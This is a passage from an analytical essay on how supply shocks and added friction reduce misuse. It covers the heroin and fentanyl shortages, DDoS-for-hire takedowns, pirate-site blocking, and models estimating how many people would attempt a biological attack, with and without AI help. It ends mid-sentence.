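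The Australian heroin drought lasted longer. In early 2001, heroin suddenly became so scarce that its price at least tripled and overdoses fell by as much as 80% within three months. In 2003, the price was still twice what it had been before the drought. A huge number of people, including farmers, helped produce heroin, but probably only a few Asian syndicates could ship large quantities to Australia.

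Events before the drought suggest that the loss of smugglers mattered more than the loss of heroin. Police seized 126 kilograms in Bangkok in January 2000 and about 100 kilograms in Vancouver that September, and neither seizure had a known effect on the market the heroin was meant to supply. The Vancouver seizure led investigators to a front company in Fiji. In October they dismantled the company, seized another 357 kilograms and removed several people who had organised the smuggling. Some researchers think this operation led the syndicates to sell elsewhere, while others doubt that policing caused the drought.

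The drought may have had benefits that lasted after supplies recovered. Most people who try heroin do so within a narrow age range, so those who reached that age during the shortage may never have started. Caulkins and Reuter also note that drug use stopped spreading rapidly around the time of four major shortages: heroin in the United States in the 1970s, cocaine there in 1989–90, heroin in Australia in 2001, and heroin in Britain around 2003. They cannot tell whether the shortages were responsible, because epidemics eventually slow down anyway as they run out of people likely to try the drug.

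### The fentanyl shortage

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, is the most important recent case. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold over 15 years, to 76,000 in 2023, then fell by over a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) attributes much of the fall to a disruption in supply, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. Around the time deaths began to fall, fentanyl became less pure, police seized less of it, and Reddit users wrote more often about shortages.

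Deaths fell in Canada at about the same time, despite very different drug policies, which supports this explanation. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by some of the same researchers, notes that Americans mainly use fentanyl made in Mexico, while Canada also produces its own. Mexican and Canadian producers both depend on chemicals from China, so a disruption there is a plausible common cause. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, also found signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to get some of the chemicals.

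No one has a good count of the firms that supply fentanyl precursors, but they appear to be few compared with the number of people who sell fentanyl. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, analysed shipments between January 2020 and September 2025 and found that supply was concentrated. China accounted for the largest share of shipments from high-risk suppliers. India sent fewer, but a higher proportion of its shipments contained chemicals relevant to fentanyl, so it could become an alternative source.

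Other researchers place the disruption elsewhere in the supply chain or doubt that it explains most of the fall in deaths. *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain* (Austin, Timbs and Potter, 2026) gives substantial credit to operations against Mexican cartels. A 2026 Cato Institute article describes a rival account by Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who argue that the pandemic temporarily pushed deaths above their long-term trend. Many of the people at greatest risk may have died during those years, leaving fewer who were likely to overdose later. The Foreign Affairs essay replies that deaths began to fall well after lockdowns ended and kept falling for two years. That timing weakens the case for a simple return to the long-term trend, but it does not rule out a drop in the number of people at greatest risk.

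The shortage may also have reduced deaths more than it reduced the number of users, because fentanyl is so potent that lower purity can prevent many deaths even if people use it as often as before.

An earlier Chinese restriction had a much shorter effect. *Stopping the flow* (Noland, Contreras and Rengifo-Keller, 2025) estimates that China's May 2019 embargo on fentanyl shipments to the United States reduced fentanyl deaths by about a quarter, but only for three to five months. By contrast, the decline that began in mid-2023 was continuing in September 2025. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) reports that deaths from all drugs fell by another 12% in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties. *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* (Driscoll, 2026) says that the decline has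 already lasted longer than experts expected, given that producers can still use other chemicals and methods.

Producers could also replace fentanyl with another drug. The Cato Institute article points to nitazenes, another family of powerful synthetic opioids, which require different precursors and are appearing more often in toxicology reports. Few users originally asked for fentanyl. Dealers adopted it because it was cheaper than heroin, and a fentanyl shortage gives them a reason to look for another substitute.

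## DDoS attacks for hire and pirated films

The markets for cheap DDoS attacks and pirated films are among the best-documented online markets. Researchers can count attacks or website visits every week and see what changes when a supplier disappears, whereas they have to infer the size of drug markets from surveys, arrests and deaths. Both online markets have many casual users and far fewer suppliers, and governments have tried to control both by closing or blocking websites.

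### What booters sell and who buys it

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Booters are websites that sell these attacks to people who lack the skill to carry them out. A month's subscription typically costs $10–20. Most attacks last only 5–10 minutes, long enough to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school's online exam. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that many customers wrongly think booters are legal, and that police believe most customers are minors.

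The DDoS-for-hire service Webstresser had more than 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018, according to Kelly, in *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*. NightmareStresser, which the US Justice Department seized in September 2026, had more than 550,000, according to experts cited by Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that seized databases gave investigators data on more than three million accounts. These figures probably overstate how many people want to launch attacks, because one person can open several accounts and some who register may never launch one.

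There are far fewer suppliers than customers. In December 2022, the FBI took about half of all active booters offline by seizing the domains of 48. Some booters only take orders and pass them to a larger service. Vu and colleagues found that ten services received 97% of the automated attack requests still arriving at the seized sites. The conference slides for *Booting the Booters*, a study of earlier police operations, describe running the servers as tedious, low-status work, which may make good administrators hard to replace.

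### What happened after arrests, sentences and takedowns

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used two sets of data to measure how police action affected the number of attacks. One came from honeypots, decoy machines that record attempts to misuse them. Many booters send small requests to other people's servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The honeypots imitated such servers and had been recording these requests since 2014. The other set came from the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. Operators could have invented these totals, but statistical tests found little sign of it, and the largest falls appeared in both sets at the same times.

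The researchers modelled how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, allowing for the long-term rise in attacks and for school holidays. They then looked for periods when the honeypots recorded far fewer attacks than the model predicted, and found five that matched a known event.

| Event | Date | Attacks compared with prediction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
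| UK court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack software | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The two longest falls followed events that affected many booters at once. Customers had used a section of HackForums to find and compare booters, so closing it made the whole market harder to use. Taking down Webstresser, the largest booter at the time, had a much briefer effect.

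The largest fall followed a sentencing, but Collier and colleagues do not conclude that sentences deter customers. The size of that fall varied greatly between countries, other events may have disrupted the market at the same time, and several other sentences had no detectable effect. The effect of arresting customers is also hard to isolate. Police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users in December 2016, when attacks were already low after the HackForums closure.

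Looking for falls in attacks and then matching them to events makes coincidences more likely, especially when there are about a dozen candidate events in under three years. Differences between countries make coincidence a less convincing explanation for some results. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not in Russia, where users had less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146%, probably in retaliation.

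### Advertisements aimed at young searchers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The advertisements targeted young people and warned that DDoS attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

During 2017, attacks on UK targets grew about 60% as fast as attacks on American ones, after adjusting for the different starting levels. During the campaign, growth in the UK stopped, while growth in the United States sped up. Growth in the UK resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues think the advertisements discouraged new customers by challenging the common belief that using a booter was harmless and effectively legal. Existing customers seem to have carried on, since attacks did not fall.

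The comparison depends on one campaign in one country. It also assumes that people mostly attack targets in their own country, because the honeypots recorded the locations of victims but not of attackers. Police in other European countries later ran similar campaigns, and Vu and colleagues describe the short-term effects as mixed. Even so, Europol, the EU's police agency, is using search advertisements again in its current campaign against booters.

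### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

The FBI and its partners seized 48 booters (DDoS-for-hire services) on 14 December 2022 and another 11 on 5 May 2023. Vu and colleagues measured the effects using two networks of honeypots, attack alerts from the security company NETSCOUT, and the attack totals booters reported themselves. After the December takedown, attacks fell by 20–40%, then recovered within about six weeks. The May takedown had no clear effect in any of the four datasets.

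Some of the December fall may have been seasonal. Two of the four data sources also showed a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound.

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. Most changed only the ending of the domain name, such as .com. All 11 of the booters seized in May returned, half of them within 42 hours. Nine of these had also been seized in December, and operators had become faster at getting a newly registered domain online.

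Vu and colleagues suggest that the December takedown had already removed the less committed operators, leaving people who were prepared to rebuild. Visits to the revived booters fell by 70% after the May takedown but recovered within two weeks, which suggests that the remaining customers were also more determined. But the May takedown was much smaller than December's and did not coincide with Christmas. The data cannot show how much each of these differences mattered.

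The NCA also set up fake booters that warned people who tried to register. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that this could make customers suspect the next booter they joined belonged to the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits over two months, but interest mostly faded within about a week. Posts on HackForums showed more fear of arrest than five years earlier, and fewer people claimed that booters were legal, but the number of attacks still recovered.

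### Measuring displacement

When a site closes, its users may give up or move to another site (displacement), and counting visits to the closed site cannot show which they did. Vu and colleagues redirected the seized domains to a page that recorded visitors. About a quarter of the 653,000 internet addresses they logged appeared at more than one seized booter, which shows that some people were looking for alternatives. However, the page could not record anyone who went straight to a booter that was still working, and internet addresses do not correspond exactly to people.

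The researchers tracked the rest of the market using estimated web traffic and the attack totals that booters reported. The revived booters attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, yet the total number of attacks recovered. Much of the old demand had probably moved to other booters, although new customers could have contributed. Two booters that together reported more than half of all attacks survived both takedowns without growing much, and most of the recovery came from new, smaller services. After the December 2018 takedown, by contrast, a single surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market.

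People can also change methods. Collier and colleagues found that booters' own attack totals began growing again in March 2019, while the attacks recorded by honeypots stayed roughly level. They think operators were switching to networks of hacked computers, which can attack a victim without using the servers that honeypots imitate. A study that measured only the original method would have overestimated the takedown's success. It is also hard to tell which users of MrDeepfakes, a large website for sexual deepfakes, stopped when it closed and which moved elsewhere.

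### Blocking one pirate site or many

British courts have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites in several waves, so researchers can compare small and large interventions in one country. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied the blocking of The Pirate Bay in May 2012, another 19 sites in November 2013, and 53 more in November 2014. The providers served about 98% of the market. The blocks removed no films from the internet, and people could still reach the sites through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

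A market research company had installed software on volunteers' computers to record which sites they visited. The blocks applied to everyone, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them. If heavy users changed their behaviour more than light users as soon as the blocks began, the blocks were the likely cause.

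Visits to the blocked sites fell by about 80–95% each time, but the effects elsewhere differed.

| Sites blocked | Other pirate sites | VPN sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | More visits to sites using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system | More visits | No lasting increase |
| 19 (2013) | Fewer visits to file-hosting sites, but no fall for BitTorrent sites | More visits | 8% more visits |
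| 53 (2014) | Fewer visits | No clear change | 7–12% more visits |

The increases in legal viewing apply to people who had used the blocked sites, and they were small in absolute terms. In 2014, a 7–12% increase meant roughly one extra visit to a paid service every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimate that blocking also made non-subscribers 1.1–1.5 percentage points more likely to subscribe. They inferred this from repeated visits to streaming sites, because they had no data on payments.

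The evidence for 2014 is the strongest because it covers 24,620 individuals, while for the earlier blocks the company released only averages for ten groups of users. Under a stricter statistical test, the increase in legal viewing in 2013 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance.

### Why it helps to block many outlets at once

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the trouble of finding a new site and learning to use it. Most users already know another site when one disappears, but when dozens disappear together, more people have to search for a replacement and risk downloading malicious software.

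This effect can grow quickly as a government blocks more sites. Suppose that each person knows three sites, chosen at random, and that the government blocks a share *b* of all sites. The share of people who no longer know a working site is then *b³*. Blocking 10% of sites leaves only 0.1% of people without one, blocking half leaves 12.5%, and blocking 90% leaves 73%. In practice, people cluster on popular sites, so blocking those first would cut off more people than in this calculation. The effect also fades as people discover new sites.

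Visits to file-hosting sites fell in 2013, but visits to BitTorrent sites did not. Many of the blocked sites had linked to films on file-hosting services, so blocking them made those films harder to find. The pattern fits this explanation better than the idea that large blocks work by making people fear punishment, because fear should have reduced all kinds of piracy.

Blocking also avoids enforcement swamping, because one court order affects every customer of an internet provider, however many of them pirate films.

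The number of outlets matters less when one of them stores the files that the others link to. Danaher and colleagues cite two studies of Megaupload, a service that stored vast numbers of pirated files. Its closure disabled links on many other sites, and one of the studies found that film studios' digital revenue rose by 6.5–8.5%. Kino.to, a popular German site, mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, which people could still reach by other routes. After it closed, new linking sites replaced it and legal viewing did not increase.

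### What a legal substitute adds

When piracy became less convenient, people could watch films legally instead. Netflix launched in the UK in January 2012, four months before internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, and paid streaming was much more popular by late 2013. The later blocks may have increased legal viewing partly because legal streaming had improved, so comparing the three waves of blocks cannot isolate the effect of blocking more sites.

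Booter customers have no comparable alternative. They can legally test their own servers, but that doesn't help someone who wants to disconnect an opponent from a game. This may help explain why the number of attacks recovered within weeks, while the shift towards legal viewing lasted for at least the three months that Danaher and colleagues observed after each block. But nobody has tested this directly, and visits to streaming services are a very different measure from attacks.

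A later study by Danaher again found that blocking increased legal viewing, but TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* notes that it also covered only a few months, so some people may have returned to piracy later. The 2020 study came from a Carnegie Mellon University research programme that received funding from the Motion Picture Association of America, although the researchers say they worked without its oversight.

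### Strength of motivation

In both markets, the effect of friction seems to depend on how much trouble people will accept to get what they want, as well as on how many people want it. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to another booter, but most did not think vDOS was worth learning a new way to pay.

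Suppose that 900 people each launch one attack a month and will give up if arranging it takes more than ten minutes. Another 100 people each launch ten a month and will spend a whole day arranging one. A control that adds an hour of work stops 90% of the users but only 47% of the attacks, since the other 100 people launch 1,000 of the original 1,900. A second hour of work would stop no one else. This would help explain how a control can discourage most users and still leave a serious problem.

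But neither market provides good evidence about the committed minority. No study followed individual booter customers to see who stopped, who moved to another service and how hard they tried to keep going. Researchers mostly infer that the people who remained were committed. A fair test would measure beforehand how much time, money or risk each person would accept.

Heavy use is a poor substitute for that measure. In 2014, the 122 people who had used the blocked pirate sites most heavily cut their average visits to other pirate sites from 179 a month to 62. Their visits to paid services rose from about one a month to three. Some of the fall in piracy would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next. Still, these people do not look like a committed minority that moved to other pirate sites, and they may have pirated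 so many films because it was easy.

When each successful misuse does limited harm, discouraging casual users can be worthwhile even if determined ones remain. Vu and colleagues argue that it would be a significant achievement to turn DDoS attacks from a mass-market crime into something only skilled individuals can do. Police time many takedowns for just before Christmas, when attacks usually increase, so even a six-week reduction can spare many victims.

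## How many people would attempt a biological attack

Researchers can count millions of visits to booters and pirate sites, but they have no similar data for biological attacks. No terrorist has caused an epidemic, and most people who have thought about trying have presumably left no record. Estimates of how many people would try therefore rely on expert judgement and comparisons with other kinds of violence, and they differ enormously.

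The number of people who would try determines how much risk AI would add by enlarging the capable population.

### Why surveys cannot find rare intent

Suppose that one person in a million would seriously try to start an epidemic, and that researchers ask a million people whether they would. Suppose also that 1% of respondents say yes because they are careless, bored or joking. The survey would then find 10,000 false cases and at most one true one, since the real plotter might lie. A larger sample would not help, because true and false cases would increase in proportion. Even if better questions removed 99% of the false answers, about 100 would remain for each true one.

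Careless answers also distort surveys of much more common attitudes. *Life events and change in support for political violence* reports that 32.8% of Americans in a 2022 survey considered violence usually or always justified for at least one political aim, and 25.3% did a year later. In 2022 Sean Westwood and co-authors argued that such surveys exaggerate support for violence, partly because some respondents don't pay attention. Righetti uses their work, which corrects for this, to estimate that about 2% of Americans consider political murder justified. Much of the difference between this estimate and the survey figures is because murder is a narrower category than violence.

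Approval also doesn't reliably predict action. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* found that most people who endorsed political violence were unwilling to take part in it themselves. A survey about epidemics would have this problem as well as the false cases.

### What a record without epidemics can show

If an event has never happened, that puts a ceiling on how common it can be. Suppose that each person has the same small chance *p* of causing an event in any year. The chance of seeing no events in *n* person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year) is

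*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If each person has a probability *p* of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of seeing no attacks in *n* person-years falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An observer who has seen none in that time can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. For example, if 3 million people go a year without an attack, the rate is probably below one per million people a year.

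By the same rule, thirty years without a deliberate epidemic suggest that the yearly chance is below about 10%. Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic caused by an individual or very small group at 0.15% a year, rising to about 1% if AI systems give substantial help. Both estimates are far below 10%. Even at 1% a year, there would be a 74% chance of no such epidemic in thirty years.

The ceiling on individual intent is almost as loose. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer and release a virus. If that many people had been capable for thirty years, that would be about 2.7 million person-years, which puts the ceiling at 1.1 attempts per million capable people a year. If only one release in five became an epidemic and the rest went unnoticed, the ceiling would be about 5.6. Showing that the rate was below 0.01 per million would require the same 89,000 people to go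 more than 3,000 years without an attack.

### Righetti's model, step by step

Righetti's model covers attackers acting alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. In the model, an epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes at least 10,000 deaths. The model leaves out larger groups, governments and diseases that do not spread between people, so it estimates only part of the risk from biological weapons.

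The table shows Righetti's central estimates. Where there are two figures, the second assumes that AI helps substantially and that nobody has added safeguards.

| Step | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
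| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

For the first row, Righetti starts with American data on degrees and wealth and scales it up to the world. The second row is much less certain. In a survey of 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests), answers about laboratory success ranged over several orders of magnitude.

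The third row covers everything that could stop a skilled person outside a well-run laboratory, including the police. Righetti's summary table labels these figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as the share who would get through. The figures apply only to people who have already managed the laboratory work. They are probably unusually able and determined, so Righetti gives them better odds than he would give the average graduate.

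Multiplying the first three rows gives 19,500 PhDs, 52,000 graduates and 26,000 others who could carry out an attack today, or 97,500 people in total. Righetti's total of 89,000 is slightly lower because it comes from simulations that draw each figure from a range. The 90% range for the total is 23,000 to 405,000.

Applying the intent rates to these groups gives a chance of just under 0.8% a year that someone releases a virus. In this calculation, one release in five becomes an epidemic, which gives the 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic. People with PhDs make up a fifth of the capable people but account for about three-quarters of the risk, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as other graduates to try. The 200 million people in the last column account for about 3% of the risk.

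With AI help, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to 1.05% a year. The risk grows less because most of the newly capable people are less likely than PhDs to intend an attack. Graduates then account for about 60% of the risk. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an average that includes the many years with no epidemic.

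Part of that increase comes from Righetti's assumption that intent rates would double for graduates and others, because more people might try if they knew AI had improved their chances. Without the doubling, the chance of an epidemic would rise only to about 0.7%. The effects of ability and intent also multiply. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

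### How many would try, including those who would fail

Righetti applies the intent rates only to people who could succeed, but others would try and fail. Applying the same rates to everyone in the first row gives 0.05 PhDs, 0.6 graduates and 2 others, or about 2.6 would-be attackers a year worldwide.

Righetti does not make this extrapolation. People without the skills may be less likely to think of such an attack, and the first row leaves out everyone who could not afford to try. The result also varies widely with the rates used, from fewer than one would-be attacker a year if all of them come from the bottom of Righetti's ranges to more than 60 if they all come from the top.

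In this model, trying means making a serious effort for at least a month. Righetti assumes that 32% of people who try would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. Of the 2.6 would-be attackers each year, about 0.2 would continue for a year, or one person every five years.

These figures come from bomb plots, other terrorists' preparations and expert forecasts. Righetti also checked them against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The figures are an attempt to estimate how much patience varies among misusers, which Clymer and colleagues need to know to judge the value of a safeguard that causes delay.

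How long people keep trying matters most for those with little training. The forecasters' answers imply that, without AI, 63% of successes among graduates would come from those who worked for at least a year. An AI system would therefore increase the risk most if it let novices succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up.

### Where the intent rates come from

Righetti estimates intent in four ways and gives most weight to past plots and other kinds of violence.

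| Evidence | Attempts per million people a year | Righetti's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Past plots involving biological weapons | about 0.01 | Plausible estimate |
| Other violence, mainly plots against US presidents | about 0.1 | Plausible estimate |
| Extremist beliefs | 0.00002–0.01 | Lower bound |
| Forecasts for biology PhDs | 1–100 | Upper bound |
| Forecasts for graduates | 0.01–100 | Upper bound |

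The highest figure is five million times the lowest. Some of that range reflects real differences between groups, but even the two methods Righetti considers most plausible give figures that differ by a factor of ten.

The estimate from past plots uses a database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It records 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which individuals pursued biological agents other than toxins. About half of those whose education is known had a degree, which implies six or seven cases among 21 million graduates over 30 years, or about 0.01 per million graduates a year. This figure counts many people who would not have wanted to start an epidemic, but the database probably misses many plots. Righetti assumes that these two errors roughly cancel out.

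In a separate review of past cases, Rose Hadshar looked at who would have pursued a pandemic agent if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong candidate, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones since 1970. Righetti uses these findings in an appendix to calculate a rate of about one in 450 million, or 0.002 per million.

Righetti also looked for other violent acts that seem about as rare as an attempt to start an epidemic. Mass shootings in the United States occur at a rate of about one per 12 million adults a year, and airline pilots deliberately crash passenger planes at a rate of about one per 3 million pilots a year. Righetti thinks attempts to start an epidemic are at least ten times rarer than either. He thinks the closest match is plotting to assassinate a US president.

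His main text and appendix give different rates for such plots. The main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million, while the appendix gives one per 400 million, or about 0.0025 per million. The appendix appears to be right, because the 32 plots took place over almost 80 years in a country that averaged about 175 million adults.

The difference could affect the final result. Righetti's intent rate for graduates, 0.03 per million, is about three times the estimate from past plots and a third of the estimate from presidential plots, which makes it roughly their geometric mean. The geometric mean of 0.01 and 0.0025 would be 0.005, a sixth of the rate he uses.

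The estimate from beliefs starts with people who might think an epidemic justified, such as members of apocalyptic groups, people who hate humanity and some radical environmentalists. Righetti estimates that there are about 450,000 such people in the United States by comparing the size of their online communities with mainstream ones. He then looks at how often jihadists, far-right extremists and environmental activists act on their views, and assumes that 10–50% of those who acted would choose an epidemic. The median result is one attempt in the United States every ten years, or about 0.0005 per million adults a year. This method could overestimate attempts because many members of online communities are joking, or underestimate them because many attackers have no clear ideology.

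The forecasts have some of the same problems as public surveys. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in a thousand would spend at least a month trying to create an epidemic weapon. Righetti calls some of the implied numbers absurd and suspects that people misread the question.

Official records probably miss many attempts. For example, the public record contains about eight incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison that does not spread from person to person. That is roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intend to use ricin, which is more than 30 times the recorded rate. They may know of cases that the police never publicised, but Righetti gives no data that would let others check their estimate.

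The extrapolated figure of 2.6 would-be attackers a year can be right only if cases are similarly undercounted. It implies almost 80 people over thirty years, but the database contains only 13 individuals who pursued biological agents of any kind, many of whom probably had no interest in epidemics. Either most attempts never become public or the intent rates are too high when applied to people without specialist training. The appendix's estimate of overall intent, one in a billion people a year, supports the second possibility, since it would mean one would-be attacker every four or five years among the same 220 million people.

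Eleven reviewers, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, used the model to make their own estimates. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have moved their estimates closer to his, but some of their ranges still did not overlap. The larger group of forecasters, who had not seen his estimates, gave medians of about 0.3% and 2%, but their question also covered laboratory accidents.

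### How many people are capable

Laboratory scientists disagree about how many of their colleagues could carry out an attack. Olvera reports two estimates for the United States in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*.

Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND starts with about 100,000 academic staff and doctoral students in biology. He assumes that 75% have the basic skills, that 20–30% of those have access to the right equipment, and that a third of those with access could work out a method on their own from published research. He estimates that 6,000–10,000 people meet all three conditions. Including private companies could raise the estimate to 9,000–30,000.

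Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, starts with 400,000–700,000 people, including technicians and scientists in industry. He assumes that 10% know how to complete the hardest step, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work unsupervised and unnoticed for long enough. That leaves 40–70 people.

The assumption about supervision explains almost all the gap. Without it, Montague's figure would be 4,000–7,000, close to Sharkey's estimate for universities. Olvera confirms that the two disagreed about whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night and about how difficult the hardest step is.

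At Righetti's intent rate for PhDs, Sharkey's highest figure implies about one attempt per century by a capable American, while Montague's implies roughly one every 60,000 years. If an AI system taught everyone the hardest step, Montague's figure would rise only tenfold, to 400–700, because the system could not give anyone private use of a laboratory.

Righetti's figure of 89,000 capable people is for the whole world. His method implies that roughly a quarter of them, or about 22,000, are American, which is within Sharkey's range once private companies are included. But most of the people Righetti counts are not professional biologists. He assumes that they would buy their own equipment, so a vigilant colleague would not stop them.

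CivAI, a non-profit that demonstrates AI risks to the public, expects much faster growth. It estimates that 30,000 people worldwide could have recreated a known virus in 2022 and 200,000 in 2025, and it projects 1.5 million for 2028 (Gross, 2025, *AI is making it easier for bad actors to create biosecurity threats*). Gross does not explain how CivAI reached these numbers. The 2025 figure is within Righetti's present-day range, and the 2028 projection is within his range with AI help.

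### Would easier weapons tempt more people?

Many biosecurity practitioners doubt that AI would make people much more likely to attempt a biological attack. The people Olvera interviewed argue that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus, control when it spreads or easily protect people on their own side. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable, and AI is making those easier to use as well. If all weapons become easier to use, an attacker has no new reason to choose a biological one.

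David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism" because they are busy. The few who do rarely have deep knowledge of biology. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet its deadliest modern biological attack is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that having the skills does not necessarily make people want to use them.

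In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns that AI could give expert abilities to malicious people of average skill. If enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it." In further passages in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual attackers as disturbed people whose behaviour is unpredictable and irrational. He thinks attacks probably would not start as soon as they became widely possible. The danger he describes is that small risks add up across millions of people over several years.

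The behaviour of trained biologists is only partial evidence against Amodei's view. People who spend years earning a doctorate may differ from those who commit mass shootings, so we can infer little from the biologists' restraint about what a mass shooter would do with the same abilities. Experts do occasionally want to cause harm, and investigators suspect that an anthrax researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

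The argument about better weapons also depends on what an attacker wants. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti suggests that groups like these avoid infectious diseases because the diseases might kill their own supporters. Someone acting alone may have no supporters to protect. A bomb suits an attacker who wants to kill particular people or win publicity, but it is a poor substitute for a biological weapon if the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible. Such people are very rare, but they still matter here because the whole dispute is about very rare people.

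Olvera and Amodei agree that technology could make biological weapons more attractive. Both mention possible diseases that affect people of a particular ancestry, which could appeal to attackers who now avoid indiscriminate weapons. Olvera notes that nobody knows whether such weapons are feasible.

This disagreement makes a large difference to Righetti's estimates. If AI enlarged the capable population as he expects but left intent rates unchanged, the chance of an epidemic would be about 0.7% a year. If everyone who became capable were then as likely to try as a biology PhD is in his model, it would be about 6%. The PhD rate is a judgement. Righetti sets it high partly because biologists are more aware of the possibility, and partly because people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. If the second reason is important, making attacks easier would also increase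 the share of people willing to attempt them.

### When almost anyone could do it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make from common materials. He argues that many cities would have been destroyed, even if the idea horrified almost everyone. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Their motives might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity.

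Bostrom's argument relies on the law of large numbers. If each person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, a large enough population will almost certainly contain people who do. At Righetti's lowest estimate of intent, 0.01 people per million per year, a population of 89,000 capable people would produce about one would-be attacker every 1,100 years. If five billion adults were capable, there would be 50 a year.

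Bostrom's argument also takes account of how much harm each weapon can do. A weapon that destroys one city threatens civilisation only if hundreds of people can use it. A biological agent that could kill billions would be a comparable threat even if it took a semi-skilled team of five a year to make, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in that case. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought biological weapons, but he does not estimate the size of the apocalyptic residual, and he leaves open whether any such technology will be invented. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a comparable economic collapse. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic, 2.5 million deaths, is about 0.03% of the world's population.

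Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns a similar idea into a formula. If *E* people can each end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is

*(1 − P)^(E × y)*

This is the formula behind the ceiling of 3/*n*, with *E × y* as the number of person-years. It gives a median survival time of about

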